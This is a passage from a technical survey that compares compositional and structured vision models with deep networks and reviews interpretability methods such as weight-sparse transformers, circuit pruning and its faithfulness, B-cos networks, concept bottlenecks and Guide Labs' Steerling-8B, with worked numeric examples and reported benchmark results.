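| 40–60% | 306 | 78.8% | 90.9% | 89.9% | 91.8% |
| 60–80% | 73 | 63.0% | 86.3% | 80.8% | 90.4% |

This is the best result for explicit structure in recognition after 2012. The compositional model, trained only on unobstructed vehicles, still beat VGG-16 trained with pasted occluders. But at the heaviest level of occlusion, that training narrowed the gap from 23 points to 10, and with only 73 photographs, 10 points amount to seven images. The task was also easier than detection, since the researchers had already cropped each photograph to one vehicle. VGG-16 was six years old by then, and they did not test larger networks.

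The design produces a map of occluders that people can inspect, even though the training images had no occluder labels. At every position, the map shows whether the object or an occluder explained the features better. The maps were more accurate when the occluders were plain white boxes than when they were natural objects with irregular outlines.

### Learning letters from a few examples

Text CAPTCHAs are the distorted words that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. In *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017), Dileep George and his colleagues at the company Vicarious described the Recursive Cortical Network (RCN), a system that could read these CAPTCHAs.

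RCN is closer to a grammar than to a convolutional network. It builds letters from pieces of contour, and its design separates outlines from surfaces and objects from backgrounds. Links between neighbouring pieces keep an outline connected while it bends, much like the horizontal links in an And-Or graph. RCN learns letters one at a time and can then interpret a string of overlapping letters it has never seen together.

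Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reports that five training examples per character were enough for RCN. Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that RCN solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs and 57–64% of three other kinds. A CAPTCHA is ineffective if software can solve it 1% of the time. In a separate test on reading text in photographs, RCN used 300 times less training data than deep networks and did better. Vicarious also found that slightly changing the spacing between letters made convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs do badly, but not RCN.

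A year later, Yousef, Hussain and Mohammed (2018), in *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, took on the same reCAPTCHAs. Vicarious had released 500 labelled images for training and 5,000 for testing. The shares of test images with at least one mistake were:

| Reader | Error |
|---|---|
| RCN | 33.4% |
| Convolutional network, original training images only | 21.7% |
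| People | 12.6% |
| Deeper convolutional network, with altered copies of the training images | 12.3% |

The network's errors included confusing capital and small letters, which are not counted as errors in the other two rows, so its real lead over RCN was larger. The altered copies were stretched, warped or inverted in brightness. AlexNet's designers had also used altered copies.

The comparison still favours the network in one way, because it learned from whole reCAPTCHAs in the style of the test, while RCN learned from individual letters. Yousef and colleagues didn't repeat the spacing test, so RCN may still have been better with an unfamiliar style. But they did disprove the idea that convolutional networks need enormous training sets for this task. Their network matched people after training on 475 images, with another 25 for checking progress, whereas Noury and Rezaei (2020), in *Deep-CAPTCHA*,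 used 500,000 generated images to reach about 98% accuracy on their own CAPTCHAs.

George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, continued to argue that efficient learning comes from the right built-in assumptions. The reCAPTCHA result is consistent with this, because convolution is also a built-in assumption, but it suggests that RCN's more specific assumptions were unnecessary for reading text in a known style.

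### Analogies between car parts

Parts may be more useful for reasoning about an object than for naming it. *Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested people and programs on problems such as "A sedan is to its door as an SUV is to what?" They chose from four pictures, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The wrong answers included the wrong part of the SUV and the right part of the sedan.

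The part-based program first divides each picture into labelled parts. It then describes the picture with 18 numbers, 13 for the share of the area that each kind of part takes up and five for the type of car. Going from the whole sedan to its door raises the share for doors and lowers the others. The program computes this change and picks the answer that changes the SUV's numbers in the most similar direction:

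(door − sedan) ≈ (answer − SUV)

| Solver | Correct |
|---|---|
| 79 people | 61% |
| Part-based program | 61% |
| Relation Network | 53% |
| Siamese Network | 38% |

The last two are deep networks trained on 27,000 analogy problems, whereas the part-based program was trained on none. The program also did worse on the problems that people found hard, such as those in which the two cars faced different ways. When Ichien and colleagues removed the pictures of the whole cars, leaving no analogy to solve, the Relation Network still got 53% of the answers right. It had learned to pick the picture that looked most like the sedan's door without being identical to it.

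This is good evidence that a part-based description can be reused for a new task. But the program still learned from a lot of data, because its first stage was a deep network trained on 30,000 computer-generated images with every part labelled. The two rival systems were not given those labels for whole cars, and the designers chose the comparison rule themselves. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of much more detailed supervision.

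### Can a dataset cover every combination?

Yuille and Liu gave a general reason to expect networks to fail where compositional models would not. A graphics program that draws one object might have 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. If each setting has 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³, or 10³⁹, different images, while a person sees about a billion images a year. The number is far larger for scenes with several objects that can hide one another. A training set can therefore contain only a tiny fraction of the possible images, and testing can't cover them all.

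Networks can fail on unusual combinations. When researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle, a network labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. A detector's average precision on a computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera angle.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the number of images to the number of examples needed. If a network learns the effect of each setting separately, it may need examples of the 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 individual values rather than their 10³⁹ combinations. Compositional models have this separation built in. Yuille and Liu considered it an open question whether deep networks could learn it.

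Vicarious' *Toward Learning a Compositional Visual Representation* (2017) describes a direct test. The researchers moved a picture of a coffee mug towards an airliner and watched the part of a network's activity that corresponded to the airliner. If the network represented the two objects separately, that activity should have stayed the same, but it changed. They then trained networks with an extra penalty:

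penalty = Σ [mask × features(image) − features(mask × image)]²

The mask keeps the airliner's region and sets everything else to zero. The penalty is zero when the airliner produces the same features with the mug beside it as it does alone. On 20 COCO categories, networks trained this way had a higher mAP than ordinary ones, though the test left out small objects, for which context matters more. So training can push a network to separate objects without an explicit grammar, even though the network may not do so on its own.

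Large models in 2026 still have trouble with some unfamiliar conditions. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tests models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Most did much worse when the object they had to pick up was mostly hidden, and several collapsed when the place where it should go was hidden. This partly supports Yuille and Liu's warning about occlusion, but when the target is completely out of sight, even a perfect list of its parts gives a program nothing to match. *LIBERO-Occ* made the model much more robust by having it imagine the scene from another viewpoint.

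CAPTCHAs provide another test, since many now involve matching icons or moving sliders. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 56.8% of a mixed set and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 59.9%. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, solved 39.3%, but training it on worked examples raised this to 84.2%. Yuille and Liu would expect general training to leave a large gap, but would have been more surprised that worked examples closed most of it.

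### Programs that call vision networks

Composition has returned in another form, in systems where a language model writes a short program to answer a question about an image. Two of these appeared at conferences in 2023: VisProg, by Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi, and ViperGPT, by Dídac Surís, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick, who had earlier worked on HOGgles. Asked whether there is a bicycle to the left of the red bench, such a system might write a program with these steps:

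1. Find every bicycle.
2. Find every bench and keep the red ones.
3. Answer "yes" if the centre of a bicycle is to the left of the centre of a red bench.

Ready-made neural networks find the objects and check the colour, and ordinary code compares the positions. The language model needs no new training, only some sample programs or a description of the available functions.

This approach has much of what the grammar researchers wanted. Its programs reuse the same detector across many questions, state the relations between objects explicitly and leave intermediate results that a person can check. If a program compares the wrong edges of the boxes, an engineer can see the mistake and correct that line. Nobody has to write the structure by hand, because the language model produces a new one for each question.

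But the program breaks down the question, not the image. It usually treats a bicycle as a single unit unless the question mentions its wheels. It also has no equivalent of the grammar's single probability for a whole parse, so a confident mistake by the bicycle detector normally carries through to the answer, as an early mistake did in Han and Zhu's program.

The steps are readable, but they don't show why the language model chose them or what makes the detector respond. A line that calls for a "bicycle" has the weakness that Wentworth saw in labelled nodes, since the name doesn't show what the network behind it detects. How much a program explains also varies. These systems can call a network that answers questions about images directly, and a program that passes the whole question to that network is one line long and explains almost nothing.

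Some newer general models carry out similar steps themselves. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can crop, enlarge and rotate an image while working on an answer. A record of those operations shows where the model looked, but the same large network then interprets what is there.

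## What does it cost to force a network's weights to be readable?

OpenAI's weight-sparse language models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. But the part of the model that performs a simple task is about 16 times smaller, and a person can sometimes follow every step. Milder constraints add much less computation but make less of the network readable.

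These models are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. For each token of text, a transformer keeps a running total, which is a list of numbers whose entries are called channels. Two kinds of layer alternate, each reading from this list and adding to it. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer consists of neurons that process each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every neuron connects to every channel.

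### Superposition

One likely reason that dense networks are hard to read is superposition. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1 | 0 |
| Pram | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Bench | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a bicycle by reading neuron 1 and treating negative values as zero. It can detect a pram by computing −0.5 × neuron 1 + 0.87 × neuron 2, which gives about 1 for a pram and zero or less for the other two. If a bicycle and a pram appear together, their contributions add up to 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0.87 on neuron 2, and both concepts register at only half strength. This does little harm if the two rarely occur together. But a person looking at neuron 2 sees a value that depends on both prams and benches.

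Storing concepts this way takes many connections, because each later neuron has to combine several earlier ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage this kind of storage by allowing each neuron only a few connections.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

The OpenAI researchers trained their models on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each grid of weights and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep only two of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2, it would keep 0.9 and −1.2. A weight set to zero can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with a dense network, and the number of weights the program keeps falls over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

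To test whether this made the models more readable, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python uses different syntax to add to each.

For each task, a pruning program looks for the smallest circuit that can still do the job. It gives every node an on-off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the running total. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. The program then adjusts the switches to minimise:

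task error + c × number of nodes left on

The constant c sets how strongly the program favours small circuits. The researchers usually required an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

### The circuit that closes a quotation

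The quotation circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

With invented values for a string that opens with a double mark, the calculation might be:

| | Opening mark | "hello" | "world" |
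|---|---|---|---|
| Mark detector | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mark type | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

To get each token's share of attention, the layer raises e to the detector's value for that token and divides by the sum of these powers for all three tokens. It then multiplies each share by its token's mark type and adds the results. The sum is +0.99, so the model closes the string with a double mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the sum would be −0.99.

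The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole network, 9 of which the task uses. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that researchers could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. Only some of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data.

### The circuit that counts brackets

A second circuit decides whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and compares the average with a threshold. Averaging works on typical code, but it can fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.07:

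| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | one, correct |
| List inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two, correct |
| The same, but longer | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | one, wrong |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | two, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. This is the strongest result in the paper, because they used a circuit to predict a specific mistake on unfamiliar input, which nobody could reliably do with the DPM. The prediction about long lists also held for dense models of similar ability, which nobody had made readable.

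The bracket circuit is harder to find than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left some other components out of their description. They could only partly explain a third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen these tasks because the circuits looked simple.

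### What the extra computation buys

The 16-fold reduction in circuit size is an average over the tasks, compared with dense models that predict code equally well. It comes from sparsity, but making a model of fixed size sparser also makes its predictions worse. Gao and colleagues could improve both readability and prediction by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider model has more possible connections, and each neuron uses fewer of them.

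This approach has worked only in small models. The researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while AlexNet had 60 million weights in 2012. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both this limit and the heavy computation as unsolved.

Networks whose weights are mostly zero need so much computing power partly because current chips are bad at skipping zeros. On Nvidia's H100, specialised units called tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Tensor cores reach this speed by multiplying whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a block of 128 × 256 weights contains about 33 nonzero weights and more than 32,000 zeros. The chip's ordinary cores can skip the zeros, but they are so much slower that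 Gao and colleagues found them worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

During training, the program calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which zeros should become nonzero. It also stores a record of each weight's past updates. The researchers' training code therefore skips little of the work that the zeros would otherwise make unnecessary.

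A chip designed for irregular sparsity would help, but it would need wiring to carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and that wiring would take up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. The disadvantage of sparse networks is partly a case of Hooker's hardware lottery, since existing chips are better suited to dense networks, but better hardware would not remove all of it. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

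Gao later called the range of 100 to 1,000 "quite pessimistic", because the team had focused on making the method work and had not tried hard to make it efficient. Gao still doubts that the method will match the efficiency of ordinary training but thinks the gap could shrink a lot. Gao also thinks a readable model 100 times behind the frontier would be valuable for research. Gao describes having to train a new model as a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*.

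### Using sparse models to explain dense ones

Even if sparse models require too much computation to use, they might still help explain the dense models that people do use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" between them at each layer. One half of the bridge converts the dense model's activity into the sparse model's, and the other half does the reverse. Training also penalises any change in the final prediction when a calculation switches from one model to the other partway through.

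A researcher can then edit a readable channel in the sparse model and translate the edit into the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then set the sparse model's quotation channel to the value it has for a single mark. When they translated this edit into the dense model, its probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made a dense model more likely to write a colon where a new line belonged, though the effect was smaller. These results are preliminary and come from four-layer models.

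It is less clear whether a sparse model trained on its own uses the same circuits as a dense one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. The circuits from the two versions had few connections in common, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The dense models' failure on long lists shows that dense and sparse models can share a weakness, but doesn't prove that they use the same circuit.

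OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one way to avoid the cost. Deleting small weights after training doesn't seem to be enough. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image-recognition transformers and found that it did not make their circuits simpler.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by replacing each grid of weights W with the product of two sparse grids:

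W ≈ A × B

A new set of units sits between A and B, each with relatively few connections in and out. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP grids in the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and then adjusted the remaining nonzero numbers. The resulting model had a prediction error of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. Making the replacement took 21 million tokens of text, while training the sparse model took 2.9 billion.

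This is a large saving for anyone who already has a dense model. But both models were only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for OpenAI's sparsest models, so they don't show that this method can produce equally simple circuits. In a much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one grid of weights.

### Does the circuit show what the model does?

A small circuit can do a task without being the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained a dense model and several sparse ones on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size, but found several cases in which the pruned circuit misrepresented the model.

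In one test, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged ___" with "him" or "her". The correct pronoun is the one that matches the first name. In the examples Drori used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. This shortcut fails when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero because they relied on a rule that fit the pruning examples and not on the one the full model used.

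Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to do this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun. Some nodes had different meanings before and after pruning.

These results weaken the evidence from circuit size, but they don't refute the work on quotations and brackets. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also tested their bracket circuit on the unpruned model. Drori criticizes the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

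Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by studying one weight at a time. Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The program scores the rule as follows:

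score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that returns when the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that returns when the program restores it everywhere else. The rule for "import" and "from" has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%, so it gets a perfect score of 1. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

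After testing the rules on ten new sets of text, the researchers counted the weights with reliable explanations:

| Model | Nonzero weights explained |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, because they have the same design and training text. It is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights more readable. But most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models remain unexplained, and a rule only shows when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The rules mostly describe one or two neighbouring tokens, so the method would miss weights with a more complex role.

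The results of Arora and colleagues suggest that dense models may have readable neurons even if their individual weights are hard to explain. The more readable those neurons are, the less a developer gains by making the weights sparse.

### Cheaper constraints

Softmax linear units, or SoLU, constrain the activity of neurons instead of their connections. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2022. A neuron with input xᵢ gives this output:

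output = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / Σ e^xⱼ

The sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.6, 0.05 and 0.05. If all three have an input of 2, each output is only 0.67. The layer therefore favours a few strong responses over many moderate ones. Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU raised the share of neurons a person could quickly explain from 35% to 60% with little loss of performance, although the gain was smaller in their largest models. They also warned that SoLU might hide some concepts in weak responses.

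*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) imposed a stricter limit. Its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, but only the eight strongest can be active for any token. A language model wrote descriptions of sampled neurons and used them to predict which passages would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for a dense model with the same prediction error, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model's MLP layers were eight times as wide as the dense model's. This is a much smaller increase than for weight-sparse models, but nobody has shown that it would stay small in a large model.

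B-cos networks make it easier to see which parts of an input led to a decision. A B-cos unit scales its weights w to length 1, written ŵ, and reduces its output when the input x and the weights point in different directions:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

For an input of length 10 with B = 2, a cosine of 0.9 reduces the output from 9 to 8.1, while a cosine of 0.3 reduces it from 3 to 0.9. Training therefore favors weights that match patterns in the input. Because B-cos networks also omit the constants that ordinary units add, the final score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each pixel. *B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that a larger B makes these contributions easier to read but lowers accuracy.

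Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, compared training B-cos networks from scratch with converting existing ones. These are the percentages of ImageNet photographs that the networks named correctly:

| Starting network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, improved weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
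| Very small vision transformer | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |

Conversion often loses little accuracy, but in the second row it loses most of the benefit of better training. In *B-cos LM* (2025), Wang, Rao and colleagues converted the language model BERT into a B-cos network for classifying texts. Accuracy fell by about one point on two tasks and by 4.2 points on a third. More recently, *FaCT* (2025) added learned concepts to B-cos networks, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extended the method to networks that process graphs. The contributions show which pixels or words counted towards an answer, but unlike the quotation circuit, they don't explain the steps in between.

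CRATE, a "white-box" transformer that Yaodong Yu, Yi Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, constrains the purpose of each layer. Its designers set a mathematical goal of compressing the data into a few simple groups and describing it with few nonzero numbers, then derived the layers as successive steps towards that goal. Like the DPM's builders, they know what each operation is for, but what the learned patterns represent still depends on training. With about 23 million weights, CRATE classified 70.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. In 2024, CRATE-α, a larger version with modified layers and more training images, reached 85.1%.

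## Can a language model be made to route its output through named concepts?

A language model can partly be made to route its output through named concepts. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model released in 2026, splits the score of every token it might produce into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a leftover. The split is exact and seems to reduce capability only slightly, at least in small models. But the published measurements don't show how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts alone, and an ordinary 32-layer network still determines which concepts are active. Most of the evidence comes from the developer, Guide Labs, which calls itself a "product-focused research company" and so has a commercial interest in the result.

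Researchers who train a weight-sparse model have to work out afterwards what its units mean. With a concept layer, they choose the names first and use labelled examples to make particular units match them.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

The idea was first tested on images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divided a network into two stages. The first turns a photograph of a bird into 112 scores for concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The second names the species using only those scores. Training reduces two errors together:

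loss = error in the species + λ × error in the concepts

The constant λ sets how much the concept errors count. If the network mistakes a grey wing for a brown one, a person can correct the wing-colour score and see whether the answer changes. The network named about 80% of the birds correctly, compared with about 83% for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, where the concepts included bone spurs, it did at least as well as an ordinary network.

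A concept score is usually a decimal between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose the first stage gives every crow 0.91 for "black wings" and every raven 0.97. Through what researchers call leakage, the second stage can then tell crows from ravens by their "black wings" scores, even though both birds have black wings.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The researchers trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, then used the two scores to separate odd digits from even ones in a set that contained no 4s or 5s. The right answer to both concept questions was always "no", so the scores should have been useless, but they gave well above the 50% accuracy expected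 from guessing.

One remedy is to train the second stage on the correct concept labels, so it never learns to use the first stage's decimal outputs. When Koh and colleagues did this with the birds, accuracy fell to about 76%. Some of the jointly trained network's accuracy may therefore have come from leakage.

### Prototypes and what people made of them

Prototype networks explain a decision with examples instead of names. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019), learns several prototypes for each bird species and ties each one to a patch of a training photograph. It scores a species by adding up how closely parts of the new photograph resemble those patches:

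score = Σ weight × similarity to prototype

The network can then show its user that it matched one bird's head to another's. But it compares learned features, and two patches with similar features may not look alike to a person, as when a DPM mistook a patch of sea for a car.

A concept layer needs to be tested on people, as Kim, Meister and colleagues did for ProtoPNet, a related prototype network and two other methods in *HIVE* (2022), with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made participants trust even wrong predictions, and did not let them reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants' judgements of which patches looked similar also often differed from the prototype networks'.

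### How Steerling-8B splits a score

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no list will cover everything people write about. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited in Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), kept the problem small by building concept sets for single tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models (2023) build predictions from several "sense vectors" per word, but the senses aren't named in advance.

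Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, the program hides random tokens and the network learns to restore them. The network writes text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several tokens of a block at once. Its backbone, a transformer with 32 layers, produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state. An ordinary model would compute its output scores directly from this list. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first divides it into three parts:

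hidden state = known part + unknown part + residual

The known part comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each has an activation between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a learned list of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each embedding by its activation and adds the results. It computes the unknown part the same way, from 101,196 unlabeled concepts. The residual is what remains of the hidden state after the module subtracts both parts.

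The last step, from the hidden state to the output scores, only multiplies and adds. Each concept's contribution to a token's score is therefore:

contribution = activation × (concept embedding · token weights)

In a made-up example, a model's hidden state has two numbers, 3 and 1. The token "bicycle" has weights (1, 0.5), and "umbrella" has weights (−0.5, 2).

| Part of the hidden state | Value | Adds to "bicycle" | Adds to "umbrella" |
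|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling: 0.9 × (2, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Weather: 0.1 × (0, 2) | (0, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Unnamed concept: 0.6 × (1, 1) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Residual | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The difference of 3 makes "bicycle" about 20 (e³) times as probable as "umbrella". Cycling accounts for most of the difference. If an engineer deletes its contribution, the scores become 1.7 and 1.4, and "bicycle" is only 1.35 times as probable.

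The deletion also raised the score of "umbrella", because cycling had been lowering it. Guide Labs had this problem when it tried to suppress a concept for publishing. The model wrote less about publishers, but unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The company now subtracts only the concept's positive contributions.

In the final version of Steerling-8B, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts can be active for any token. A person could read a list of that length for one token, but not for every token in a long answer.

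### Labelling a trillion tokens by machine

Song-Chun Zhu needed an institute full of people to label the parts of objects for his image grammars. Guide Labs had language models do nearly all of the equivalent work, in three stages:

1. Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model, read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 descriptive tags for each. This produced about 14 million different tags.
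2. A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups. Mistral rejected about 17,000 groups as incoherent and named the others, and further rounds merged near-duplicates until about 33,000 concepts remained.
3. A much smaller model learned to assign the concepts, along with a few labels for tone and similar attributes, and then labelled 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

In the third stage, a labeller with 0.6 billion parameters would need roughly 2% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

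The labels are loose, however. On passages the labeller had not seen, Mistral's ratings of the concepts' relevance averaged 2.94, where 2 means weakly present and 3 moderately present. Guide Labs also showed people only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and an incoherent list in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 of the concepts, people rated the machine's names at 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people at 3.50. So the machine's names fit about as well as human ones would, but some of the concepts are themselves muddled.

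A label applies to a whole passage and doesn't say which tokens express the concept, just as the DPM's training boxes didn't mark the parts. Steerling-8B learns from the probability that a concept appears at least once:

P(passage) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If three tokens have activations of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.84. One token with a high activation is enough to give the passage a high value, and the model has to determine which token that is.

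Training also uses three other losses. The first is the ordinary error in predicting tokens. The second trains the unknown part to fill in what the correct known concepts leave out, and the third penalises it for repeating them. Some of the residual is also deleted at random during training, so the model can't depend on it too heavily.

### The price in small models

To measure how much a concept module worsens prediction, Guide Labs trained a family of ordinary next-token models, a family of ordinary diffusion models, and a version of each family with the module added. It reports that the module adds a small amount to the prediction error, and that this amount stays fixed as the models grow over three orders of magnitude of computation.

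The direct comparison covers a much narrower range. The ordinary models used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, and the models with concepts used between 10¹⁹ and 3.1 × 10²⁰. Together they span about a fiftyfold range, but they overlap over only about a tenfold range. The larger span includes Steerling-8B, which used 7.6 × 10²² operations and has no ordinary counterpart trained on the same data.

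Encouragingly, among the small models, error fell slightly faster with added computation in those with concepts than in the ordinary ones, probably because the fixed list of concepts hinders the smallest models most. The concept module makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model and about 4% in Steerling-8B. But the fitted curves are unreliable for very large models, because they imply that with unlimited computation the models with concepts would predict text better than the ordinary ones, which is hard to believe.

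Guide Labs also used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's error. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual error was 2.72, which is somewhat worse, though a simpler forecast missed by four times as much.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B had an average score of 51.6%. Guide Labs describes this as within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Separating the two mathematics tests from the other five gives a less flattering picture:

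| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Five general tests | Two mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 61.8% | 26.2% | 51.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2 | 64.0% | 8.7% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2 | 64.3% | 11.7% | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 2 | 66.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 | 76.9% | 43.3% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5 | 70.4% | 35.4% | 60.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16 | 71.1% | 32.4% | 60.0% |

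Steerling-8B came last on the general tests. It scored higher overall than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek because of its mathematics results. A final round of training on mathematics, code and other selected text had raised its score on one mathematics test from 14% to 44%. LLaDA, another diffusion model, used about twice the computation and scored 10 points higher overall than Steerling-8B. The models it was compared with date from 2023 to early 2025, so none is close to the current frontier.

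This table can't show how much the concept module reduced performance, because the models also differ in their data and training. Guide Labs made at least one damaging mistake that had nothing to do with concepts. Late in the main training run, it hid so many tokens that scores on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from their peak. The comparison between matched small models is better evidence, and it suggests that the module reduces performance only slightly.

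### How much passes through the named concepts?

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the announcement of the model, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. After the final round of training, the figure was 87.6%. The company calculates it as follows:

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

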